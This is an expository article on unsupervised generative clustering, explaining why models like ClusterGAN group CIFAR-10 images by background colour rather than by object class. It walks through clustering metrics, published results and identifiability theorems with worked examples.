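# Why unsupervised generative models group images by colour and background rather than by human categories, and what mutual-information objectives can change

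## Generative clustering, CIFAR-10 and how clusters are scored against labels

Clustering means dividing a dataset into groups of similar items without using labels. Certain generative models, which produce new images resembling those in a training set, do this as a by-product. One of their inputs is a number with only a few possible values, and after training each value yields images of one kind. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, these kinds very nearly match the ten digits. *ClusterGAN* (Mukherjee, Asnani and colleagues, 2018) reports that on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the same kind of model grouped images of different objects by their shared blue or white background. The puzzle is why the groups match human categories on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

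### Turning a generator into a clusterer

In statistical terms a generative model is a probability distribution p(x) over images x, and training adjusts it until images like those in the training set are probable. Many such models contain latent variables, meaning quantities that help to produce an image but that the dataset does not record. For clustering, the important one is the cluster code c. It has K possible values, the researcher fixes K in advance, and the value names the cluster to which an image belongs. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, write the probability of an image as a sum over clusters:

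p(x) = Σₖ p(x | c = k) · p(c = k), with k running from 1 to K

Here p(c = k) is the share of images that cluster k produces, and p(x | c = k) describes what those images look like. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given image came from cluster k is p(x | c = k) · p(c = k) / p(x). Assigning every image to its most probable cluster gives a partition, a division of the dataset into non-overlapping clusters. Ohl and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves of equal width, centred at −1 and 2. If the two clusters are equally common, the boundary falls halfway between the centres, at 0.5, and every point to its left goes to the first cluster.

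A bell curve is not flexible enough to model images, so a neural network called the generator replaces it. Its inputs are the cluster code and a continuous latent, a list of real numbers meant to capture variation within a cluster, such as the slant of a digit. Holding the code fixed and redrawing the continuous latent produces many images from one cluster. To assign an existing image to a cluster, most designs add an encoder, a second network that maps an image back to latent values. Nothing in these equations refers to digits or birds. Ohl and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed definition of a cluster, so every method relies on its own assumption about what makes items belong together.

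A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training set. With D for the discriminator, G for the generator and z for the generator's latent input, training revolves around one quantity:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over training images and the second is over generated ones. Training alternates between updating the discriminator to raise the quantity and updating the generator to lower it. If training succeeds, the distribution of generated images matches that of real ones. A plain GAN has no encoder.

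A variational autoencoder (VAE) has one from the start. Its encoder turns an image into a probability distribution q(z | x) over latent values, and its generator, which in this setting goes by the name of decoder, turns latent values back into an image. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering*, give the quantity that training maximises, a lower bound on log p(x):

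E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the image well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output moves away from a fixed distribution p(z), usually a Gaussian.

To train a diffusion model, random noise is added to images in amounts ranging from barely visible to overwhelming, and a network learns to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise a little at a time. The standard version has no cluster code, and its starting noise has as many values as the image, so any clustering has to come from an added code or from the network's hidden layers.

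### Two datasets and where their labels came from

MNIST contains 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of single digits, in greyscale, at 28 × 28 pixels. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges assembled it from scans that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. They scaled every digit to a common size and centred it.

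CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million that groups at MIT and New York University had gathered by entering English nouns into search engines. The search term supplied a rough label for each image, but *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes these labels as "extremely unreliable".

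People therefore had to check the images. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), the dataset's creators chose search terms for each class using WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by meaning, and paid students to go through the images found under those terms. They then verified the students' selections and removed near-duplicates. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that each student worked on one class, rejected images that didn't belong to it, and was paid by the hour, which gave no incentive to rush. Line drawings, cartoons and pictures with several objects of the same class were excluded, according to *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019).

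The CIFAR-10 class names were chosen first, and images were then searched for and checked to fit them, rather than grouped by resemblance. A class can therefore be as varied as the things its name covers. When Recht and colleagues traced the images back to their search terms, they found that the most common term among the airplanes was "stealth bomber", with "stealth fighter" third. They also noted that pictures of fire trucks have rather different image statistics from pictures of dump trucks. Some class boundaries are conventions. Krizhevsky explains in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that "automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

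This history helps to explain why the two datasets cluster so differently. MNIST images differ in almost nothing but the handwriting. Each has a black background, no colour, and one digit of standard size in the middle. Two 1s share much of their ink, while a 1 and a 0 share little. Ward's method, which uses no neural network, can exploit this. It starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the squared distances within clusters. In tests by Mukherjee and colleagues, it placed 64% of MNIST images correctly, where chance is about 10%. Digit identity therefore accounts for a large part of the pixel differences, though slant and thickness clearly account for some too.

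The class of a CIFAR-10 image determines far fewer of its pixels. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) shows ten test images of the class "bird" that differ in species, viewpoint, lighting and background. A dark bird against a pale sky and a pale bird against dark leaves can differ at nearly every pixel, and the dark bird may well be closer in pixel distance to a dark airplane in the same sky. *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks on CIFAR-10* (Krizhevsky, 2010) notes that the interior of an image is much more likely than its borders to hold useful hints about the class. But a band only four pixels wide around the edge contains 448 of the 1,024 pixels, or 44% of the image, and a distance summed over pixels counts those pixels as much as the interior ones.

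Image statistics also give a reason to expect overall lightness to have a large influence. Krizhevsky (2009) computed the covariance between every pair of the 3,072 values that make up each image, across the Tiny Images collection, and all the covariances were positive. If one pixel is brighter than average, every other pixel tends to be brighter too. The Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that, when all covariances are positive, the direction of greatest variation raises or lowers all the values together. The largest single way in which these images differ is therefore their overall lightness. CIFAR-10 is a selection of ten kinds of object from this collection, so its statistics could differ somewhat.

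The pixels do contain information about the class. The best networks that Recht and colleagues tested in 2018, which were trained with labels, classified 97.1% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. But this information makes up a small part of the total variation, and a method without labels has to separate it from the rest.

### Scoring a partition against the labels

Labels play no part in the training of a clustering model. Researchers bring them in afterwards, to measure how far the partition agrees with the semantic categories, meaning the classes that people assign by what an image depicts. The numbering of clusters is arbitrary, so cluster 3 need not hold the digit 3, and a score has to allow for that. Clustering accuracy (ACC) does so by matching clusters one-to-one with classes in the best possible way and then counting the share of images that end up with the right label.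 In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, lightly adapted, with yᵢ for the class of image i, cᵢ for its cluster and g for a matching:

ACC = max over g of (1/N) · Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = g(cᵢ)}

The term in braces is 1 when the labels agree and 0 otherwise. With ten clusters there are 3,628,800 possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Suppose that a model has sorted twelve images, four from each of three classes, strictly by background:

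| Cluster | Airplane | Bird | Frog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White background | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Blue background | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Green or brown background | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The three clusters can be matched to the three classes in six ways. Pairing white with airplane, blue with bird and green or brown with frog gives 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 correct images. Swapping airplane and bird gives 0 + 2 + 4 = 6, and the other four matchings give 5, 5, 1 and 0. The highest total is 7, so ACC is 7/12, or about 0.58.

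Purity is a looser measure that assigns each cluster its own most common class, even if two clusters get the same one. Here the white and blue clusters would both count as airplane, giving a purity of 8/12, or 0.67. The distinction matters because Mukherjee and colleagues use the abbreviation ACC for what they call "clustering purity". The two measures are almost equal when a partition is nearly perfect, but can differ more when it is poor.

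For ten classes of equal size and ten clusters, the chance level of ACC is 0.10. Random assignment places about a tenth of the images correctly under any given matching of clusters to classes, and choosing the best matching afterwards raises the score very little when there are thousands of images. No partition can score below 0.10, because ten matchings can together cover every cell of the ten-by-ten table of clusters and classes exactly once. Their correct counts then add up to the whole dataset, so at least one matching must get at least a tenth of the images right.

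The adjusted Rand index (ARI) works with pairs of images. A pair counts as an agreement if its two images share both a cluster and a class, or share neither. The twelve images form 66 pairs, of which 45 agree, so the unadjusted Rand index is 0.68. That looks respectable until one works out what shuffling would give: with the same cluster sizes and class sizes, random assignment yields 0.56 on average. The adjustment subtracts this expected value and rescales the result so that chance sits at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

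ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

For the table above it comes to about 0.28.

All these scores are well above chance, although the imaginary model used only the background. Airplanes tend to appear against sky and frogs against leaves or mud, so grouping images by background also partly sorts them by class. A middling score on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that a model has grouped images by their objects, and finding out what the images in a cluster have in common requires looking at them.

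### Entropy and mutual information

The remaining common score, normalised mutual information, rests on two quantities from information theory that also appear in the training objectives of many clustering models. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a cluster code with probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(c) = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

and with the natural logarithm its unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when every image falls into one cluster, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K clusters are equally large. For ten clusters the maximum is about 2.30 nats.

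Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. Between an image x and its cluster code c it is

I(x;c) = H(c) − H(c|x)

where H(c|x) is the uncertainty about the cluster that remains, on average, once the image is known. Because H(c|x) cannot fall below 0 and H(c) cannot exceed ln K, mutual information has a ceiling of ln K. It reaches the ceiling when the clusters are equal in size and each image belongs to one of them with certainty. The quantity is symmetric, so I(x;c) also measures how much the code reveals about the image. With a table of counts anyone can compute it exactly. For variables such as whole images that is rarely possible, since, as Zhou and colleagues note, traditional estimates are tractable only for discrete variables or known distributions.

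Normalised mutual information (NMI) applies the idea to clusters c and classes y, and divides by the average of the two entropies so that the result lies between 0 and 1:

NMI = I(c;y) / (½ · [H(c) + H(y)])

In the twelve-image example the three classes are equally common, so H(y) is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. A white background leaves no uncertainty about an image's class, a blue one leaves 0.64 nats, and a green or brown one leaves 0.68. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by cluster size, is 0.56 nats, so the mutual information is 0.54. The entropy of the clusters is 0.96 nats, which gives an NMI of 0.53. NMI doesn't match clusters to classes as ACC does, so splitting the airplanes into two pure clusters lowers NMI less than it lowers ACC.

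The data-processing inequality limits the information any network layer can contain. If b is computed from a alone, b cannot contain more information about a third variable y than a does, which is written I(y;b) ≤ I(y;a). For example, a greyscale copy of a CIFAR-10 photograph cannot contain more information about whether the picture shows a frog than the colour original does, and it may contain less because the green has been removed.

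## What ClusterGAN learned on digits and on CIFAR-10

The latent inputs of an ordinary GAN are hard to cluster. For each training image, one can search for the input from which the generator would produce it, then look for groups among these inputs. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that if the search succeeds, the inputs follow the distribution used in training, usually a single Gaussian, which has no gaps to separate groups. They also tried a mixture of Gaussians, but this failed on MNIST too. In DeLiGAN, an earlier model with such a mixture as its input, the components tended to crowd together until some became redundant. ClusterGAN therefore builds gaps into the input distribution from the start.

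### A latent input with gaps

The input z consists of two lists of numbers placed end to end. One is the cluster code in one-hot form, which means a list of K numbers with a 1 in the position of the chosen cluster and 0 everywhere else. The other is the continuous latent, which for MNIST holds 30 values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.10:

z = (zₙ, z_c), with zₙ ~ N(0, 0.10² · I) and z_c = e_k

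Here e_k is the one-hot vector for cluster k, and every k from 1 to K is equally likely. The full input has 40 numbers for MNIST and 60 for CIFAR-10, 50 of which form the continuous part.

With a standard deviation of 0.10, practically every noise value lies between −0.6 and 0.6, well short of the 1 that marks the cluster. For 30 noise values with standard deviation σ, the average squared distance between two independent draws is 60σ². At σ = 0.10 this is 0.6, so two inputs with the same code are typically about 0.77 apart. Different codes add 2 to the squared distance, which puts the two inputs about 1.61 apart. At σ = 1, a common choice for GANs, the distances would be about 7.7 and 7.9. The code would then barely affect the distance between inputs, and the generator could easily learn to ignore it.

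Mukherjee and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data drawn from ten Gaussians in 100 dimensions. A GAN with an ordinary Gaussian input and a non-linear generator reached an accuracy of 0.73. A GAN with the one-hot input recovered the ten groups perfectly, even though its generator was linear. A linear map of Gaussian noise alone can only produce another single Gaussian, but with the one-hot input the generator can produce all ten by adding the centre of group k to the noise.

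On MNIST, the same input was enough to make each code value produce one digit, without an encoder or any extra term in the loss, a result the researchers call surprising. They checked it with a classifier trained with labels, which was 99.2% accurate on test digits. The classifier identified 97% of the generated images as the digit that belonged to their code. To cluster real images with this simplified model, the researchers fixed each code value in turn and adjusted the noise until the generated image matched the real one as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. This was slow, taking 5,000 optimisation steps per image, but it placed 95% of the digits correctly.

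### The encoder and the full loss

For digits, the researchers reasoned, the strokes correspond well to the category, whereas more complicated images call for more structure in training. So they added an encoder, whose output is as long as z. The last K numbers pass through a softmax, a function that turns them into K positive numbers with a sum of 1, and these serve as probabilities for the K codes. Write Fₙ(x) for the encoder's estimate of the noise and F_c(x) for its probabilities. Training then revolves around this quantity:

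E[q(D(x))] + E[q(1 − D(G(z)))] + βₙ · E[‖zₙ − Fₙ(G(z))‖²] + β_c · E[H(z_c, F_c(G(z)))]

The first two terms are the usual adversarial GAN objective, and the generator and encoder are both updated to lower the total. ClusterGAN uses q(x) = x instead of the logarithm in a standard GAN. This follows the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted score rather than a probability. ClusterGAN also adds a penalty that keeps this score from changing too steeply.

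The third term is the squared error in recovering the noise. The fourth is the cross-entropy between the true code and the encoder's probabilities. For a one-hot code, this equals minus the logarithm of the probability the encoder gives to the right cluster. If that probability is 0.9, the term is 0.11 nats; if the encoder spreads its probability evenly over ten clusters, the term is 2.30 nats. Lowering this term also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the generated image. The weights on the third and fourth terms, βₙ and β_c, were both 10 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures in MNIST's format, βₙ was 0, so only the code had to be recoverable.

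The recovery terms act on the generator as well as the encoder. They push the generator to make images from which the code is easy to recover, and any visible feature that identifies the code is enough, whether it is the shape of a 7 or a blue sky.

ClusterGAN assigns a real image to a cluster by passing it through the encoder once and choosing the code with the highest probability. But both recovery terms are averages over generated images only, so the encoder is never trained on real images, and its assignments are reliable only to the extent that the generated images resemble real ones. They evidently did on MNIST. When Mukherjee and colleagues passed unseen digits through the encoder and then back through the generator, the mean squared difference between original and copy was only 0.038.

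### Results on digits and clothing

The table compares ClusterGAN with a stripped-down version of itself, with Ward's method, and with InfoGAN, an earlier GAN trained to increase the mutual information between some of its latent inputs and the image.

| Method | MNIST, ACC | MNIST, NMI | Fashion-MNIST, ACC | Fashion-MNIST, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClusterGAN | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| One-hot input without encoder | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
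| InfoGAN | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Ward's method on pixels | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On MNIST, the encoder and its recovery terms did not improve these scores. The close match between clusters and digits came from the discrete input and the nature of the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the encoder added seven points, but the result was still only eight points above Ward's method. Some of Fashion-MNIST's ten classes look very alike, such as pullovers, coats and shirts. When the researchers merged similar classes to leave five, ClusterGAN's score rose to 0.73. The version of the paper that Mukherjee and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2019 has the same loss and scores. *Balanced Self Paced Learning for Generative Adversarial Clustering Network* (2019) describes a different model, also called ClusterGAN, whose discriminator evaluates pairs of images and latent values and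 whose scores do not belong with those above.

Every method in the table received the true number of classes. On MNIST the researchers also gave ClusterGAN wrong values of K:

| K | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACC | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

They concluded that having too many clusters does little harm, while having too few does a lot. With K = 7, however, the model scored about as well as it could have, because seven clusters can represent at most seven digits, and the seven most common digits make up about 72% of MNIST. The number of clusters doesn't explain the drop to 0.84 at K = 13 if the scores are purity, as the paper states. Splitting a digit between two clusters doesn't lower purity, so thirteen clean clusters would still have scored close to 1. The lower score would mean that some of the clusters mixed different digits.

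Another reason to treat 0.95 as an upper figure is that labels were used to choose the run it came from. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each model five times, sometimes changing one setting between runs, kept the run with the best purity on a validation set, and reported its score on separate test images. Measuring purity requires labels, even though the training used none. The competing GANs had the same advantage, so the comparison between them is fair. But someone with only unlabelled images could not choose a run this way, and might end up with one of the other four, which scored lower by an unknown amount.

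### Blue and white backgrounds on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 result takes up one paragraph and one figure in the paper's supplement. The figure shows images generated from two of the code values. One value produced images with a blue background, and the other produced mostly white images. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the blue background appears across the airplane, bird and ship categories.

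ClusterGAN's explanation is that an unsupervised model learns whichever representation separates the images most easily, and that nothing pushes this representation towards the higher-level meaning of the labels. In a single sentence, the paper proposes "maximizing mutual information between an intermediate convolutional layer and the generated image" as a way to keep the higher-level content intact, and it leaves the attempt to future work. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. The proposal does not specify which network's layer to use, and in the CIFAR-10 model the generator, the discriminator and the encoder each have several.

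This is very weak evidence. The figure shows images for only two of the ten code values, so the other eight could correspond to anything from a third background colour to a single category such as horses. The supplement gives no clustering score for CIFAR-10 and no measurement of colour. The researchers also did not test the explanation, for instance by training on greyscale copies of the images to see whether the groups changed. The figure contains only generated images, so it is unclear how the encoder grouped the real photographs.

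However, Piróg and Kwaśnicka (2023) independently made a similar observation in *Snapshot Spectral Clustering*, using a quite different method to cluster CIFAR-10. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and saved its encoder at several points during training. They combined the compressed images from all these snapshots into one measure of similarity and used it to cluster the dataset. Few of the resulting clusters matched a class. Three of the others had formed around a dominant background colour, one green, one blue and one white. They saw no such clusters on MNIST, where the digits have almost no background.

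Piróg and Kwaśnicka used no discriminator, so the blue and white groups are unlikely to be a quirk of GANs. They also looked at real photographs rather than generated ones. But they too judged by eye, from examples, and they had expected backgrounds to matter before they began. Like Mukherjee and colleagues, they note that an unsupervised objective doesn't specify which similarities count, but they also suspect that their network was too small to capture more than low-level features.

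A third example comes from *AutoNovel* (2021), a method that can cluster images without labels, starting from a network trained to predict how far an image has been rotated. On CIFAR-10 it confused airplanes and birds with ships, the same three classes that Mukherjee and colleagues name. The paper attributes this to their shared blue background, and the confusion of cats with dogs to similar poses and colours. A table of confusions shows which classes a model mixes, but the reasons given for the mixing are the researchers' interpretation.

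### A later comparison of generative clusterers

The supplement's two pictures had no accompanying score for several years, until Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) provided one in *Regularized Wasserstein Distance for Discrete Generative Modeling and Clustering Analysis*. They propose their own clustering method and compare it with earlier generative models, which they say they evaluated under a single protocol. Their ACC uses one-to-one matching. The table gives a selection of their results, with ACC in per cent. The baseline, K-means, works on raw pixels. It places K centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps.

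| Method | MNIST, ACC | CIFAR-10, ACC | CIFAR-10, NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means on pixels | 53.24 | 23.60 | 0.102 |
| VaDE, a VAE with one latent Gaussian per cluster | 94.46 | 26.65 | 0.151 |
| ClusterGAN | 95.00 | 28.12 | 0.156 |
| ClusterDDPM, which clusters with a diffusion model | 94.73 | 28.90 | 0.160 |
| VaGAN, a deep generative model with a mixture model | 95.75 | 30.20 | 0.172 |

ClusterGAN beat k-means by almost 42 percentage points on MNIST, but by only four and a half on CIFAR-10. Chance accuracy is 10%, so k-means, which compares raw pixels, already achieved most of ClusterGAN's improvement over chance on the photographs. The other models had similar results, even though a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model learn in very different ways. GAN-EM, another GAN-based method in the comparison, got 94.93% of the digits right but scored 23.14% on CIFAR-10, slightly below k-means.

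The final clustering step doesn't seem to be the main limit on accuracy either. Ye and colleagues describe ClusterGAN as producing features that k-means or a Gaussian mixture then clusters, which is less direct than reading off the most probable code. When they applied their own clustering method to ClusterGAN's features, CIFAR-10 accuracy rose only from 28.12% to 29.15%, presumably because the features held little usable information about the classes.

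These numbers need some care because they come from one group, and the paper gives a single figure for each method without the spread over repeated runs. For ClusterDDPM, the group got 94.73% on MNIST using the official code, while the original paper reported 97.67%. The ClusterGAN scores on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST match those in the 2018 paper to the last decimal, even though the 2018 figures are purity and the new ones are meant to be one-to-one accuracy, and the two measures could easily differ on Fashion-MNIST. The group may have copied these scores, but it can't have copied the CIFAR-10 score from the 2018 paper, which doesn't report one.

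The comparison also includes COIL-20, a set of photographs of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle in front of a black background. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that each code value generated one object in various rotations, and Ye and colleagues report 77.00% for ClusterGAN on this dataset and 47.33% for k-means. So the model can group pictures of solid objects by what they depict when the background is constant. However, each class in COIL-20 is a single physical object, while "bird" in CIFAR-10 includes animals as different as ostriches and sparrows. The varied backgrounds in CIFAR-10 and the greater variety within its classes could therefore explain the difference in results equally well.

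### Low accuracy without any colour

The 28% does not confirm that ClusterGAN sorted the photographs by colour. A failed experiment in Zhang and Liu's *Converge to Surprise* (2026) shows why. Their method is not generative. It divides an image's pixels like the squares of a chessboard, shows a network the white squares and the black squares separately, and rewards it when both halves land in the same cluster more often than chance would predict. The method reached 98.3% accuracy on MNIST, but about 23% on CIFAR-10 when each half received its own random colour tint, so that absolute colour could not help to match them.

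Zhang and Liu then removed colour altogether. Accuracy on smoothed greyscale images was 19.6% or 20.0%, depending on whether they also rotated the halves. They also tried a Sobel filter, which keeps only changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, leaving a map of the photograph's edges. Accuracy then ranged from 20.5% to 23.7%. A model can therefore do as badly on CIFAR-10 without colour as with it. Zhang and Liu suspect that the network relied instead on the broad layout of light and dark, or on where the edges were densest.

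They also concede that their training procedure was weak. It estimated each update from only 32 random variations of a network with over 100,000 parameters, which they consider too coarse for telling a cat from a dog. We therefore cannot infer from this experiment what ClusterGAN's clusters have in common. It does show that an accuracy between 20% and 30% is compatible with several kinds of low-level grouping, and that removing colour is not enough to make the clusters follow semantic categories.

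### Measuring colour inside a cluster

To find out whether clusters follow colour, one has to measure colour. *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (2023) contains a suitable score, devised for groups of images that k-means has formed. It converts every pixel to a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people, divides that space into eight regions, and records what share of an image's pixels falls into each. If cᵢ and cⱼ are the resulting lists for two images and c̄ is their average, the colour similarity is

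C = 1 − ½ · [KL(cᵢ ‖ c̄) + KL(cⱼ ‖ c̄)]

With logarithms to base 2, C is 1 when the two images have the same mix of colours and 0 when they share none. For example, suppose a dark bird fills a quarter of one picture and pale sky fills the rest. A second picture with a dark airplane of the same size in the same sky gives C = 1. A picture of the same bird in front of green leaves gives C = 0.25, because the two pictures share only the bird's colour, which fills a quarter of the pixels.

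Applying the score to the CIFAR-10 clusters would properly test the claim of Mukherjee and colleagues. One would average C over pairs of real images within each cluster, within each of the ten classes, and within random groups of equal size. If colour drives the partition, the average should be much higher for the clusters than for the classes or the random groups. Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report such an average, and Piróg and Kwaśnicka relied on inspection.

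*Multi-Facet Clustering Variational Autoencoders* (2021) comes closest to such a test in a generative model. Its VAE learns several partitions of the same images at once. On SVHN, a collection of real colour photographs of house numbers, a version with two partitions grouped the images by digit in one and by background colour in the other. On 3DShapes, a set of computer-drawn rooms that each contain one object, the two partitions followed the object's shape and the floor's colour. Because 3DShapes includes a record of every colour used, the researchers could score how well cluster membership predicted floor and wall colour, just as others score it against object classes. CIFAR-10 has no such record of its backgrounds.

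## Why matching the data does not single out one partition

Many different partitions are compatible with the same distribution of images, and a dataset with only four distinct images is enough to show this.

### The two-factor example

An example dataset contains grey images of 1,024 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The background takes up 700 pixels, which all have the value 0.2 in some images and 0.8 in the others. Another 100 pixels show an object, either a square or a cross. The square raises some of these pixels 0.3 above their mean and lowers the rest 0.3 below it, and the cross does the opposite. The remaining 224 pixels never change. Background and shape are independent, and both values of each are equally likely. The dataset therefore contains a dark square, a dark cross, a light square and a light cross (dark and light refer to the background), each with probability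 1/4.

Now take a model whose cluster code has two equally likely values. At least three partitions are open to it:

| What the code follows | Images when c = 1 | Images when c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | dark square, dark cross | light square, light cross |
| Shape | dark square, light square | dark cross, light cross |
| Parity | dark square, light cross | dark cross, light square |

Parity depends on both factors together. If dark and square each count as 0, and light and cross each count as 1, the code records whether the sum is even or odd.

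In every row, each image belongs to exactly one cluster and makes up half of it. The probability of a dark square, for example, is

p(x) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c) = ½ · ½ + ½ · 0 = ¼

and the same sum gives 1/4 for the other images, whichever row one uses. The continuous latent supplies what the code leaves out. If the code sets the background, the sign of one noise value can set the shape. If the code sets the shape, the sign can set the background. For parity, the sign sets the background, and the generator works out the shape from the background and the code. A sufficiently flexible generator can follow any of these rules. An ordinary neural network has to approximate the sudden jump between two images, but it can do so as closely as one likes.

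All three models give the training images the same average log-probability, ln ¼, or −1.39 nats. A GAN's discriminator cannot distinguish the models either, because it receives only images and all three produce the same ones. But if shape is the class label, the shape partition has an accuracy of 1.0 and an NMI of 1, while the other two have an accuracy of 0.5 (chance level for two classes) and an NMI of 0.

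The same argument applies to any dataset and any partition. A model can give each cluster its actual share of the images and its actual distribution, and summing over the clusters then gives p(x). This holds whether the clusters are the ten classes of CIFAR-10, ten background colours, or ten random groups. A generator can also match p(x) while ignoring the code c, by drawing from the whole dataset for every value of c. A perfect match to the data is therefore no evidence that the code follows one property rather than another.

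### What the argument leaves open

The argument requires a generator that can represent whatever distribution a cluster has, but real models have limited capacity. If each cluster could produce only one average image with independent noise on every pixel, two clusters could not reproduce the four images exactly, and the three partitions would no longer fit equally well. Neural networks are much more flexible than this, but they still represent some distributions more easily than others. In a VAE whose encoder is too simple, the gap between log p(x) and the lower bound used in training can also differ between partitions.

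Training also influences the partition, because gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, so it reaches some solutions more easily than others. On photographs, it tends to reach groupings by colour and background first. The example implies that this preference comes from something other than the match to p(x), such as the network's architecture, the form of its latent input, extra terms in the loss or the training procedure. It gives no reason to think that a trained model's partition is random.

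### Kleinberg's theorem

Researchers sometimes cite a well-known theorem as proof that clustering has no correct answer. Kleinberg, in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between a set of points and return a partition. He listed three properties that one might want such a function to have:

- **Scale-invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the partition unchanged.
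- **Richness:** for every possible partition, some set of distances produces it.
- **Consistency:** shrinking distances within clusters and stretching distances between clusters leaves the partition unchanged.

No function has all three properties when there are two or more points. With the four images, richness requires some distances to produce two clusters, one dark and one light, and other distances to produce four clusters of one image each. Consistency implies that each of these partitions has a lower and an upper threshold, such that the function must return that partition whenever all distances within its clusters are below the lower threshold and all distances between its clusters are above the upper one. Suppose the two dark images are close together, the two light ones are too, and the pairs are very far apart, so that the distances satisfy the thresholds for two clusters. Multiplying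 all the distances by a large enough number puts every image far from every other, which satisfies the thresholds for four clusters. The function must then return four clusters, but scale-invariance requires it to return the same two as before.

Any two of the properties are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a method that repeatedly merges the clusters whose nearest members are closest together. If it stops at a fixed number of clusters, it satisfies scale-invariance and consistency but not richness. ClusterGAN and its relatives also fix the number of clusters in advance, so they give up richness and the theorem does not rule them out.

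Kleinberg's theorem also takes the distances as given, so it does not determine which distances to use in the two-factor example. Nearby images share a shape if the distance counts only the object's pixels, and a brightness if it counts only background pixels. The theorem does not imply that two partitions of a particular dataset are equally good.

### The disentanglement theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a result much closer to the two-factor argument. A representation is disentangled if each of its numbers follows a single factor, such as brightness or shape. The theorem assumes a continuous latent z with at least two independent components, so that its density is a product:

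p(z) = p(z₁) · p(z₂) · … · p(z_d), with d > 1

Under this assumption, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, but changing any one component of z changes every component of f(z) almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). A second generator can take f(z) as its input, invert f, and then apply the original generator. Both generators produce the same distribution of images, even though their latents, z and f(z), are completely entangled with each other.

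Two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 make this concrete. Let z₁ control the brightness of the background and z₂ the roundness of an object, and define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

These are again two independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but changing u₁ alone now affects both brightness and roundness. Because both generators produce the same images, a method that receives only images cannot identify the true one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that unlimited data would not help. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would alter, such as uniform ones.

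The theorem concerns latents with a density, so it does not apply directly to a cluster code, but parity provides a discrete counterpart. Background and parity together determine the shape, and they behave like two independent coin flips, just as background and shape do. A model with one code for background and another for parity therefore satisfies the same independence condition as a model with codes for background and shape, the two factors we would recognise.

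Locatello and colleagues note that although the result rules out success on arbitrary generative processes, the process behind real images may have structure that suits a particular kind of network. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* also allows that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution.

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven datasets with known factors. They compared six training objectives, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. The objective alone explained 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores, the objective and strength together explained 59%, and the seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error, the VAE's lower bound and other scores that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs with high disentanglement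 scores.

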